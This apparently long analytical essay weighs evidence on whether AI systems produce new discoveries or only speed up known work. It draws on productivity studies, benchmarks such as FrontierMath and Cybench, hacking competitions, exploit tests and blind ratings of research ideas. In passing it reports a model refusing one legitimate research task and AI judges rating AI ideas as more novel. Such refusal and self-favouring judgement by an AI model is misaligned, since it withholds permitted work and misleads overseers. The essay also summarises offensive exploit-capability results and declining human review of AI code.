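The measured gain was 180% in commits but only 30% in releases. Demirer and colleagues examined four large marketplaces for apps and other software, and found more new apps overall but no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The share of apps that failed to reach even a modest audience rose. The data can't show whether the additional apps are poor or people need longer to find them.

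Developers chose whether to adopt the tools, so some of the measured effect may come from developers being busy with a project when they adopted them. Demirer and colleagues guarded against this by matching developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity and by running the same analysis on coding tools without AI. They had no data on most software that companies write for internal use, and they could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

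To explain why the gains shrink, they use a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. The important quantity is the elasticity of substitution, which describes how easily more of one ingredient can make up for a shortage of the other. At zero it can't do so at all, and Demirer and colleagues estimate a low value of 0.25. For a single stage in which both ingredients matter equally (a simplification), that gives

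output = (½ × upstream⁻³ + ½ × effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

When the upstream supply and human effort are both 1, output is also 1. If AI doubles the upstream supply while human effort stays the same, output rises by only 21%. A tenfold increase in supply raises output by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. Further gains have to come from more human effort or from automating the human part as well.

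*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) documents this at one company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests per person within a year. The study used records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, and accounted for general trends using colleagues whose AI use had not changed in the same months.

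The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. He and colleagues attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI. They can't tell how much of the rest, which reached all developers at once in early 2026, was due to AI. Only about 12% came immediately when a developer adopted the tools, and the gain then grew with use. The gain was also much larger in newer code (44%) than in code begun before 2022 (12%, which could be chance). These patterns may help explain why experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025 in an often-cited experiment, which covered a short period and mature projects.

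The developers were probably producing more real code, not just splitting their work into smaller pieces, as a public target tempts people to do. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than pull requests overall. But He and colleagues did not measure the code's value, and the company was an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on spending.

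Human code review fell behind as pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold and the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. AI reviewers took on much of the work. The proportion of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but provides little evidence about slower damage.

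It is less certain that human review is declining elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of open-source AI projects at 224 organisations, found that people reviewed pull requests with traces of AI less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared under a different weighting of contributors. In a much smaller trial, *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026), three teams logged 33 exchanges with AI assistants and recorded no decision about 27 of them. Some teams may have been too busy to fill in the log, but all three complained of more output than they could take in. Less review would also make discoveries harder to detect, because if an agent did put a new idea into a program, someone would have to read the code closely to notice it.

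### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies use their own systems for AI research, where most of the work is digital. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model), according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

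If the chances of success are independent, agents would complete a project that needs one task of each type without human help only about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). People are therefore still needed for the weaker step, however well the agents handle the stronger one.

The success rate rose quickly, from 23% to 46% in seven months, but it is hard to tell exactly how much the agents improved because researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The rate could rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers learned to pick tasks that suit them, or it could understate the improvement if researchers started handing over harder tasks.

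Either way, the figure measures speed-up. If someone can estimate that a task would take a human two to four hours, it is usually a known kind of task. An agent might invent a new method while doing it, but that success would add no more to the completion rate than a routine one. OpenAI also tracks lines of code changed and the number of research experiments. Among the GitHub developers, lines of code exaggerated the final gain more than the other measures did, and a count of experiments doesn't show whose idea they were or what anyone learned from them.

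### Where new ideas could show up

Even a rise in the number of scientific discoveries would not show that AI was contributing new ideas. Scientists put most of the time they save back into research, so faster paperwork and coding could lead to more discoveries even if people came up with every important idea. Crediting AI with an idea requires knowing who proposed it.

OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics on a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. When scientists were looking for a direction, they often asked ChatGPT to suggest what to investigate. Once they were working on a specific question, they typically supplied the idea themselves and asked ChatGPT to criticise or refine it. According to the report, 68% of the scientists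 used ChatGPT to develop research ideas.

These figures show that AI has many opportunities to contribute an idea, but not how often it contributes a good one. To find out, a company could follow a sample of proposals, with the scientists' permission, to see which led to confirmed results, then commission a prior-art audit of those results. If a result passed the audit and its central idea first appeared in the model's reply, it would be much better evidence of discovery than any amount of use. Heavy use may even be concentrated on work that is already routine for the model. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) draws on 207,000 research sessions. According to Business Science Daily's *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), it found that scientists use AI most where it already performs well, rather than on the problems they consider hardest.

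The difficulty of checking results also affects which fields show confirmed discoveries first. A mathematician can check a proof against formal rules, but a biologist checking an AI's prediction of a protein's function has to make the protein and test it in a living system. If AI had equally good ideas in both fields, the mathematical ones would be confirmed years earlier. A shortage of confirmed discoveries in biology is therefore weaker evidence against AI's inventiveness than a similar shortage in mathematics would be.

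Another approach is bibliometrics, the statistical study of papers and citations. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) finds that AI benefits individual scientists while the range of science as a whole narrows. Both can happen at once. Suppose ten scientists each study a different topic, then all move to the same four topics because AI works well there. Each may publish more and collect more citations, although the field now covers four topics instead of ten.

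That pattern fits the survey answers about safer projects, and we would expect it if AI mostly made existing lines of research more productive. It is only moderate evidence that AI isn't producing new ideas, because researchers can also crowd into a few topics after a breakthrough. The study dates from December 2024, so it can't cover the research agents of 2026.

Bibliometric researchers measure originality, as distinct from breadth, with an index of disruptiveness. They calculate it from later papers that cite a given paper or the sources it relied on. Each later paper scores +1 if it cites the given paper but none of its sources, −1 if it cites both, and 0 if it cites only the sources. The index is the average of these scores. If 60 later papers cite only the given paper, 20 cite both and 20 cite only the sources, the index is (60 − 20) ÷ 100, or 0.4. A high value suggests that the paper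 replaced the work that came before it.

Comparing AI-assisted papers with similar papers written without AI would come closer to answering the question than counting hours or lines of code. But the index depends on citation habits, which AI writing tools may change even when a paper contains no new ideas. Papers from 2026 will also need years to collect enough citations for the index to be useful.

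One study that seemed to measure AI's effect on discovery directly should not count as evidence. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then at MIT, posted it in November 2024, and journalists cited it widely. After an internal review, MIT stated that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", according to an editor's note in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025).

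## Benchmark scores and hacking competitions

Citation records take years to build up, while a company can publish a benchmark score on the day it releases a model. But when a benchmark's answers are already known, a high score can't by itself show that AI has found something nobody knew.

### How a model can earn a high score

Cybench has 40 tasks from four professional capture-the-flag competitions. The tasks were chosen to be recent as of 2024 and to vary widely in difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The 2024 and 2025 scores below come from the "unguided" version, in which the model gets no list of intermediate steps.

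FrontierMath tests research-level mathematics. Expert mathematicians wrote the problems for the benchmark, and Epoch AI keeps nearly all of them private. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the field several hours, and the hardest take days. Every problem has a definite answer, often a whole number. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and a computer awards one point if it is right, so nobody has to read the reasoning.

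A model can earn that point in very different ways, and the score is the same for each. It might remember a published solution to a nearly identical problem, recognise the type of problem and carry out a standard method correctly, or have the same insight as the setter. On FrontierMath, it might also work out a few small cases, spot a pattern and get the right number without a proof. Even a real insight would usually be new only in Boden's personal sense, because the setter had it first.

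### Cybench and FrontierMath from 2024 to 2026

Tier 4 is FrontierMath's hardest group of problems. Tiers 1–3 are the main set.

| Date | Cybench | FrontierMath, main set | FrontierMath, Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 35% | 2% | |
| Autumn 2025 | | | 13% (GPT-5 Pro) |
| End of 2025 | 82% | 41% | |
| January 2026 | | | 31% (GPT-5.2 Pro) |
| April 2026 | 100% (Claude Mythos Preview) | | |
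| Mid-2026 | | 87% (Claude Fable 5) | 88% (Claude Fable 5) |
| September 2026 | | 94% | 98% (GPT-6 Astra), then 100% (GPT-6.1 Sol) |

Epoch AI supplied the figures for late 2024 and the end of 2025. The 2% was out of date within weeks, when OpenAI's o3 reached 24%. AI World reports that Anthropic described Cybench in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as "no longer useful for tracking capability progression". Mythos Preview then solved every Cybench task at the first attempt. The 94% for FrontierMath comes from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). The last Tier 4 score, which LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4* dates to 29 September, leaves no room to measure further progress on that tier.

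The FrontierMath series also changed over this period. In November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on models' reasoning tenfold, according to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. On 12 June 2026 it released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12. A faulty problem can cause a correct answer to be marked wrong. In one Tier 4 case, the grading program rejected correct answers from five versions of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Some of the rise from 41% to 94% therefore probably comes from repairs to the test.

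### Remembered solutions and fresh tests

Contamination means that a test's solutions, or something close to them, were in a model's training data. FrontierMath uses private problems to guard against this, but according to Garry's List, OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to the solutions of 237 of the 290 private problems in the original main set and 28 of the 48 in Tier 4. Epoch AI held back the rest. If a model did much better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the others, there would be reason to suspect that the solutions had leaked into its training data.

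By September 2026, scores were too high to leave room for such a gap. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 97.6% on Tier 4, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems, so Astra missed at most one problem that OpenAI had never seen. Claude Fable 5 reached 88% although Anthropic lacked OpenAI's access to the problems. Remembered solutions are therefore a poor explanation for the recent scores. The remaining explanations are insight and skill with known methods, which the scores can't separate.

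Memory is a more serious possibility in security, because the usual tests use flaws whose descriptions and fixes are public. Astra got its perfect score on old browser flaws in a benchmark called ExploitBench. Scores were much lower on OpenAI's second set, which used flaws from June to August 2026.

| Model | Older flaws (ExploitBench) | Flaws from June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |
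| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |

Either recall or a harder test could produce a drop like this. ExploitBench also gives partial credit for 16 stages of an attack, while OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of complete success, so the columns may not measure the same thing. Comparing the two models within the right-hand column avoids most of these problems. Astra did about seven times as well as its predecessor on recent flaws, so its lead can't be mostly memory, though it may still come entirely from skill with known techniques.

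Anthropic ran into the same difficulty in April 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports two in-house tests. The first repeated an exercise in exploiting flaws that an earlier model, Opus 4.6, had found in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 had produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

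The second test used about 7,000 entry points into roughly a thousand open-source projects. Each model got one run per entry point. The researchers graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of the program's flow).

| Tier reached | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 (each) | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150–175 | 595 together with tier 2 |
| 2 | About 100 | |
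| 3 | 1 | A handful together with tier 4 |
| 4 | 0 | |
| 5 | 0 | 10 |

Mythos Preview had by then mostly saturated Anthropic's benchmarks. Carlini and colleagues also noted that when a test uses known flaws, it is hard to tell whether the model has a new ability or "simply remembered the solution". For both reasons, they turned to searching real software for zero-days, previously unknown flaws that could not have been in the training data, and concluded that any such find "must be genuine". The model didn't copy such a find, but it may still be only a new instance of a known kind of flaw.

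### AI teams in live competitions

Organisers of hacking competitions write new puzzles for each event, so a model cannot have memorised the exact answers. Anthropic (2025) entered Claude in seven competitions between February and June 2025, five of which used puzzles.

| Competition in 2025 | Puzzles Claude solved | Place |
|---|---|---|
| PicoCTF, aimed at high-school students | 32 of 41 | 297th of 10,460 |
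| Hack The Box, AI against humans | 19 of 20 | 30th of 161 |
| Airbnb, for technology companies | 15 of 30 | 39th of about 180 |
| PlaidCTF, expert level | 0 | |
| DEF CON qualifier, expert level | 0 | |

At the Airbnb event, Claude solved 13 puzzles in the first hour, when it was in fourth place, and only two more in the next two days. This fits a system that either recognises a puzzle quickly or has no good way to approach it. Claude solved nothing at PlaidCTF, but neither did about 70% of all the teams that entered, which makes its result less damning.

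Human experts still had an edge at the end of 2025. That November, the training company Hack The Box gave the same 36 puzzles to teams with AI and teams without. One team without AI solved all of them, and the best team with AI solved 32, according to Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (2026). But the best teams with AI worked three to four times faster. Across all teams, those with AI solved puzzles at 3.2 times the rate of those without, and among the top 5% of teams, at 1.69 times the rate.

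A few months later, perfect scores became common in the easier competitions. At BSidesSF, which has easy to medium puzzles, only one team came close to solving everything in 2025. In 2026 sixteen teams did, according to Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026). The top ten had automated the whole process, and most puzzles were solved within minutes of their release. Ties went to the fastest team, so winning depended largely on who could run more and better agents. At Hack The Box's 2026 benchmark event, 15 teams solved every puzzle, up from three in 2025, though the puzzles also differed between years.

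The puzzles that agents still fail may help show how they solve the others. The security company's writer notes that easier puzzles are often small variations on published ones, and that competitors post thorough write-ups of their solutions. Members of a semi-retired top team said that AI did worse on attacks against symmetric ciphers, which have fewer write-ups, and on the internals of poorly documented software. If success depends on how much has been published about a type of puzzle, that suggests the agents are using known techniques. But the evidence is anecdotal, and people may find the same puzzles hard for the same reason.

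A former member of a top-ten team argues in *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that public scoreboards now mostly measure how well teams organise their AI agents and how much they can spend. The essay concedes that AI still can't solve some puzzles in the hardest finals. It also notes that competitions "were never meant to be security research", which makes them a poor place to look for discoveries even when the scoreboard works. PlaidCTF has stopped running, so nobody can repeat Claude's 2025 attempt with a newer model.

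AI has done less well against opponents who can adapt. In Anthropic's two defence contests of 2025, where student teams protect a network from live attackers, Claude came 10th of 28 and then 6th of 9. The New York Times' *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) reports that an Anthropic team of up to 32 agents, working with little human help, finished 7th of 11 in a 2026 contest against ten teams of eight students. The ranking is only a rough comparison, because the AI team faced separate attackers, who used AI agents themselves.

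In *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*, Debono (2026) proposes contests without a fixed top score. In one that Debono ran in June 2026, teams reverse-engineered an unfamiliar shooting game and wrote programs to play it against each other. Every team took a different approach, and there was no official solution to match. An unexpected winning strategy in such a contest would be better evidence of a new idea than finding another hidden string, if somebody examined the strategy.

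### Jumps, smooth rises and first solutions

A sudden jump in scores can look like evidence that a model has acquired a new kind of ability. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in February 2026 that the length of security tasks AI can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both beat that trend by a wide margin, according to The Decoder, and it was unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

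But steady improvement in familiar skills can produce a jump in how often a model completes a long task. Suppose an attack takes 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and success at each step is independent. If a model's success rate per step rises from 85% to 95%, its chance of completing the attack rises from 4% to 36%. Something similar happened in the AI Security Institute's simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which had no active defenders. The average number of steps completed rose moderately, from 16 for Opus 4.6 to 22 for Mythos Preview. Yet *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in three of its ten attempts.

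A smooth rise in scores doesn't rule out new ideas either, because an average over hundreds of problems would barely change if a new insight solved two of them. Tests that are nearly saturated can also hide a jump in ability. GPT-5.5 scored about as well as Mythos Preview on several older security tests that were nearly saturated, but Mythos Preview was well ahead at writing exploits on newer ones.

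Problems that no earlier model had solved are more informative. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 Pro solved 15 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems, including four that no model had solved before, and mathematicians gave the solutions mostly good reviews, with some complaints about imprecise explanations. However, some first solutions are luck. A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in twenty independent attempts. By October 2025, models had together solved 57% of FrontierMath at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, although the best single score at the end of that year was 41%.

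Mythos Preview solved the institute's expert-level security puzzles 73% of the time, averaged over five runs, so luck doesn't explain its success. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. But the puzzle writers built each one around an existing solution. We would expect firsts like this as models improve, whether AI is making new discoveries or only speeding up known work, so the likelihood ratio stays close to 1 unless an expert finds something unexpected in the solution.

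### Benchmarks made of unsolved problems

When AI is tested on problems that nobody has solved, it can't recall the answer, and any success is at least a new instance. Such tests are hard to grade because there is no known answer to compare with. Epoch AI's first attempt, FrontierMath: Open Problems, which began as a pilot in January 2026, uses problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as a particular graph or polynomial, and each problem has its own checking program. This method favours constructions over general theorems. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* roughly estimates that between 10% and 40% of the problems may have no solution of the required kind.

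GPT-5.4 Pro initially solved none of them. An AI first solved one in March 2026, a conjecture about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019. The problem had the lowest of the four importance grades, "Moderately Interesting", but Brian planned to publish the solution, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. Epoch AI removed the problem on 31 July because, in hindsight, it was not notable enough.

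Such a removal may be correct, since a problem can look deep only because few people have tried it. But if people re-examine solved problems more often than unsolved ones, the benchmark will understate what AI has done. It would be fairer to keep the original grade on record and report any later change beside it.

Epoch AI also struggled to decide who had solved a problem. In August it credited humans with solving an algebra problem about the Mathieu group M₂₃, because one of the solvers said the boundary between human and AI reasoning was unclear. The next day it provisionally credited AI with constructing a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 1s and −1s in which any two rows match in exactly half their positions, although three people had worked on it with Claude. In September it added a "human + AI" label for problems that people would probably not have solved without AI.

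*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) addresses several of these problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website on the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, selected 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, so the problems can include general theorems, and a model can earn a point by disproving a false conjecture. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours and no human help. The results include failures, whereas company announcements seldom disclose how many problems the model tried.

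| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (known answers) | FrontierMath Erdős (open problems) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 0 of 68 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88% | 0 of 68 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 2 of 68 |

Astra solved two problems that the other models had each failed. Adamczewski and Bloom made further attempts with Astra, and it solved one problem in all six of its attempts and the other in all four. Two successes against none could be chance, but with these repeated results, Astra was reliably better, at least on these problems. This could not have been inferred from its ten-point lead over Claude on Tier 4.

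With larger budgets, Astra solved three more of the 68, at a total computing cost of over $220,000. Another 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems all failed. These figures understate mathematical ability, because a model may find a proof but reach its spending limit while writing it in Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case in which the Lean version of an 18-page AI proof from earlier in the year ran to 1.2 million lines.

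Bloom expected a solution to any of the 68 problems to contain important new ideas "with high probability". If so, solving one would be much stronger evidence of discovery than success on Tier 4. But Bloom made this prediction before anyone had seen a solution, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that even a famous problem may need only a small change to existing methods. In July 2026, Epoch AI judged that the most impressive AI results in mathematics had so far applied known techniques, and that developing new theory to solve a problem would be a significant step forward.

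The First Proof project tries to judge originality as part of the grading. Mathematicians contribute problems from their own research that they have solved but never published, and expert referees assess the correctness and novelty of each answer without knowing who wrote it. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems earned a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. An answer can pass without containing a new idea, and referees have to grade each new system's answers afresh, but their comments on novelty address whether AI is making new discoveries more directly than a percentage score does.

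Open-problem benchmarks also become less useful as people and AI systems solve the problems. By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures had solutions, many from a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). None of the models Epoch AI had tested by then had training data from after June, so none could have learned those solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can leave out conjectures solved before each model's training data ended, but this makes the test smaller each time.

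## Controlled experiments on research ideas and research judgement

Even an unsolved Erdős conjecture is a question that a person chose and stated precisely. Much of a researcher's skill lies in deciding what to try when there isn't time to try everything. Several groups have compared how well AI and people make that decision. Some had the ideas carried out and measured the results, while others asked experts to rate written proposals.

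### TasteVal: which experiment to run next

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI systems plan experiments in AI research. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. TasteVal doesn't test the choice of problem, because every task provides the problem.

Jaffe and Sherburn keep the eight tasks secret so no later model can train on them, but they published the instructions for a similar task they didn't use. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens (word fragments) of training text from about five billion tokens of raw web pages in nine languages. A fixed program trains a small language model on the selection, and the score depends on how well that model predicts clean text in all nine languages. Nobody knows the best selection, so the AI being tested can't have memorized it.

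To separate judgement from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn divided the work between two roles. The Researcher, the model under test, describes an experiment in words and later reads a report of the results. The Coder, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code, and is not told whether the Researcher is a person or a model. Each attempt may use up to 40 hours on one H100, an Nvidia chip for AI work, and last up to 120 hours in total.

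The human standard came from 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. They had the same Coder and limits, and could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. Jaffe and Sherburn paid them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for it.

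The main measure is a ratio of computing times:

compute multiplier = expert's computing time to reach a score ÷ model's computing time to reach the same score

The two attempts usually end at different scores, so Jaffe and Sherburn compare how long each took to reach the lower one. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach that score and the model takes 20, the multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the 20 models, with an average multiplier of 2.3. At that rate, it would need about 17 hours of computing to match a result that took the best expert 40. An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary. Less than a year earlier, *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* had reached the conclusion in its title, but it tested models on judging finished papers.

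The 2.3 figure has a wide 95% interval, from 1.15 to 4.37, mainly because multipliers often differ by orders of magnitude between tasks. It is also indirect for the newest models, because Jaffe and Sherburn compared them with the older Opus 5.0 and then multiplied the result by Opus 5.0's ratio to the experts. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but leaving that task out for everyone barely changes the result.

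Jaffe and Sherburn have more confidence in the trend. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. But they found no acceleration when they ignored computing time, as the models' final score relative to the expert's doubled every 14.6 months throughout. The recent acceleration is therefore much more in how soon models reach a given result than in how good their final results are.

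### Whether efficient experiments contain new ideas

A researcher can be efficient without being original, so Jaffe and Sherburn also sorted the submissions by novelty. They took 30 submissions from each of 18 models (540 in total) and had Claude Fable 5.0 search the web for precedents. They also labelled all the experts' submissions.

| Class | Meaning | Experts' submissions | Models' submissions |
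|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | An existing recipe, perhaps with adjusted settings | 20% | Majority in runs with a multiplier below 0.5 |
| Composed | Published parts in a combination nobody had published | 72% | Majority in runs with a multiplier of 0.5 or more |
| Modified | At least one part with a changed structure | 8% | Rare before GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Invented | At least one part with no precedent | None | None |

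Composed submissions are literally new combinations, which would put them on the third rung of the ladder. But few would pass patent law's test of non-obviousness, because the experts made such combinations most of the time, within a five-day limit. Opus 5.5 seems to be better than the experts at something they do routinely.

The lack of inventions is weak evidence about what models can do. If the submissions were independent, zero in 540 would put the models' overall rate of invention below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. But only 30 of the 540 came from Opus 5.5, and zero in 30 is compatible with a rate of almost 10%. Jaffe and Sherburn also checked about 1,600 experiments from the most efficient tenth of runs and found no inventions there either, which makes a rate that high unlikely. The experts invented nothing either, so the tasks may not have required invention. Having five days,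 one chip and a clear target favors adapting methods that already work.

Other results help explain how a model can be efficient without inventing anything. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the results of earlier ones. Models have now closed half the gap between the accuracy of guessing that the score won't change and the best accuracy that random variation allows. A researcher who can predict an experiment's result doesn't need to run it. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think for longer between experiments, it often wrote down numerical predictions and conditions for stopping, and searched the literature more widely. It also became about 1.4 times as efficient, though that gain could be due to chance.

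Models were worse than the experts at telling whether an improvement was real. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied from run to run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check. Models may also depend on having a clear target. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few to be sure of the drop, but it would matter because research that leads to a new kind of idea seldom starts with a scoring program.

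A model that knew existing methods very well and planned carefully could score 2.3 on TasteVal. The headline result therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1, although it matters a great deal for how fast AI research can go.

### Experts' ratings of AI ideas

Another approach is to ask experts whether an idea is new. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle language. The researchers wrote ideas and reviewed human and AI ideas without knowing which were which. They rated the AI ideas as more novel and slightly less feasible, and the difference in novelty was statistically significant.

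According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the AI system generated 4,000 candidate ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. This gave it an advantage that no person has, because the reviewers compared its highest-ranked ideas with whatever each expert came up with.

In a follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas, some from experts and some from AI. Reviewers then rated the finished projects. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* gives the average changes from the earlier ratings, which used a ten-point scale.

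| Rating | Change for AI ideas | Change for experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

As proposals, AI ideas scored well above human ideas on effectiveness, at 6.00 against 4.83. Once the projects were finished, the AI ideas scored below the human ones, at 4.13 against 4.78, though that difference could be due to chance. Reviewers can only speculate about whether an idea will work until they see the results of the finished project.

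The drop in novelty is harder to explain, because a failed experiment doesn't make an idea less novel. Perhaps the AI proposals sounded newer than they were, and the details of a real project made their resemblance to earlier work clear. Or perhaps reviewers gave disappointing projects lower scores on everything, including novelty. The first study's finding about novelty did not hold in the second, at least for the AI systems of that time and for a few dozen projects in one field.

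Reviewers can also miss copying if nobody asks them to look for it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, gave 50 AI-written research documents to 13 experts and asked them to search for similar existing work. The experts judged that 24% of the documents either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from one, without credit. Automatic plagiarism detectors did not catch this. With only 50 documents, the true share could plausibly be from 14% to 37%. The count may also be too high or too low, since people told to look for resemblances can see too many and still miss papers they have never read. The results suggest that a blind rating can't replace this kind of prior-art audit.

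### Ratings of newer models, and AI as the judge

*IdeaTaste* (November 2026) repeated the blind comparison with six language models, four of them from 2026. Reviewers scored AI proposals and actual 2026 papers from 0 to 100. The AI proposals scored about 2 to 15 points lower on six measures and slightly higher on one.

This doesn't mean that AI ideas have got worse since 2024. The ideas in the 2026 papers were stronger competition than ideas written for a study, because researchers had already judged them worth pursuing and writing up. The blinding also worked poorly. Reviewers labelled AI proposals as AI-generated 46 percentage points more often than they did human papers, and a reviewer who recognises an AI proposal may mark it down. The reviewers had no finished projects to judge, so the comparison can't show whether the gap between ideas and results has narrowed.

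Experts are expensive, so many researchers use AI systems to rate ideas instead. Evidence from June 2026 suggests that AI ratings of novelty are unreliable. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) used 25,139 expert ratings to check automatic measures of novelty. It found that AI judges agreed only weakly with the experts, often gave nearly everything the same middling score, and rated AI ideas as more novel than human ones. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found that AI judges consistently called AI-written research questions highly novel, while human experts disagreed. Many of the questions were narrow or stayed close to a source text, which the judges tended to miss unless the researchers told them to check.

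A newer judge, GPT-6 Astra, did better in *InsightPro* (2026). Three experts rated 72 ideas from 12 fields, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.57 with each other. Astra's ratings had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts', so it agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves. However, Astra had generated all of the ideas. A general tendency to overrate AI ideas would have raised every score without changing the correlation, so this test could not have detected the bias found in June.

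A correlation of 0.57 also shows how unsettled the human standard is. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety proposals and looked for cases on which experienced researchers agree. Even so, Anthropic estimates that a researcher would agree with the benchmark's verdicts only 77% of the time.

Comparing AI ideas with later research reduces the reliance on opinion. *HindSight* (2026) compared 200 AI ideas with papers that appeared later. Ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel were less likely to match a later paper, with a correlation of −0.29. *HindSight* attributes this to judges overvaluing ideas that merely sound new. That is plausible, but a truly original idea would often lack a match too, because nobody else had thought of it. Matching later papers is a good test of whether AI can anticipate where a field is going, but it can count against original ideas.

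### Models that know only the past

A date-cutoff test avoids some of these problems by using discoveries whose importance is already clear. Researchers train a model only on texts from before a certain year, then see whether it can make a discovery that came later. If it succeeds, the idea is new only in Boden's personal sense, but the model can't have remembered it.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. A model that knew only what people knew in 1911 would have to rediscover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on reporting by *Nature*, describes the proposal and several attempts at such tests.

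A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein had his idea about the falling person in 1907 and published the principle he drew from it well before 1911, so the model could read it. Even Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly derive the theory from there, though that would still be an extraordinary feat, since it took Einstein years. A test of the conceptual jump itself would need texts that stop before 1907.

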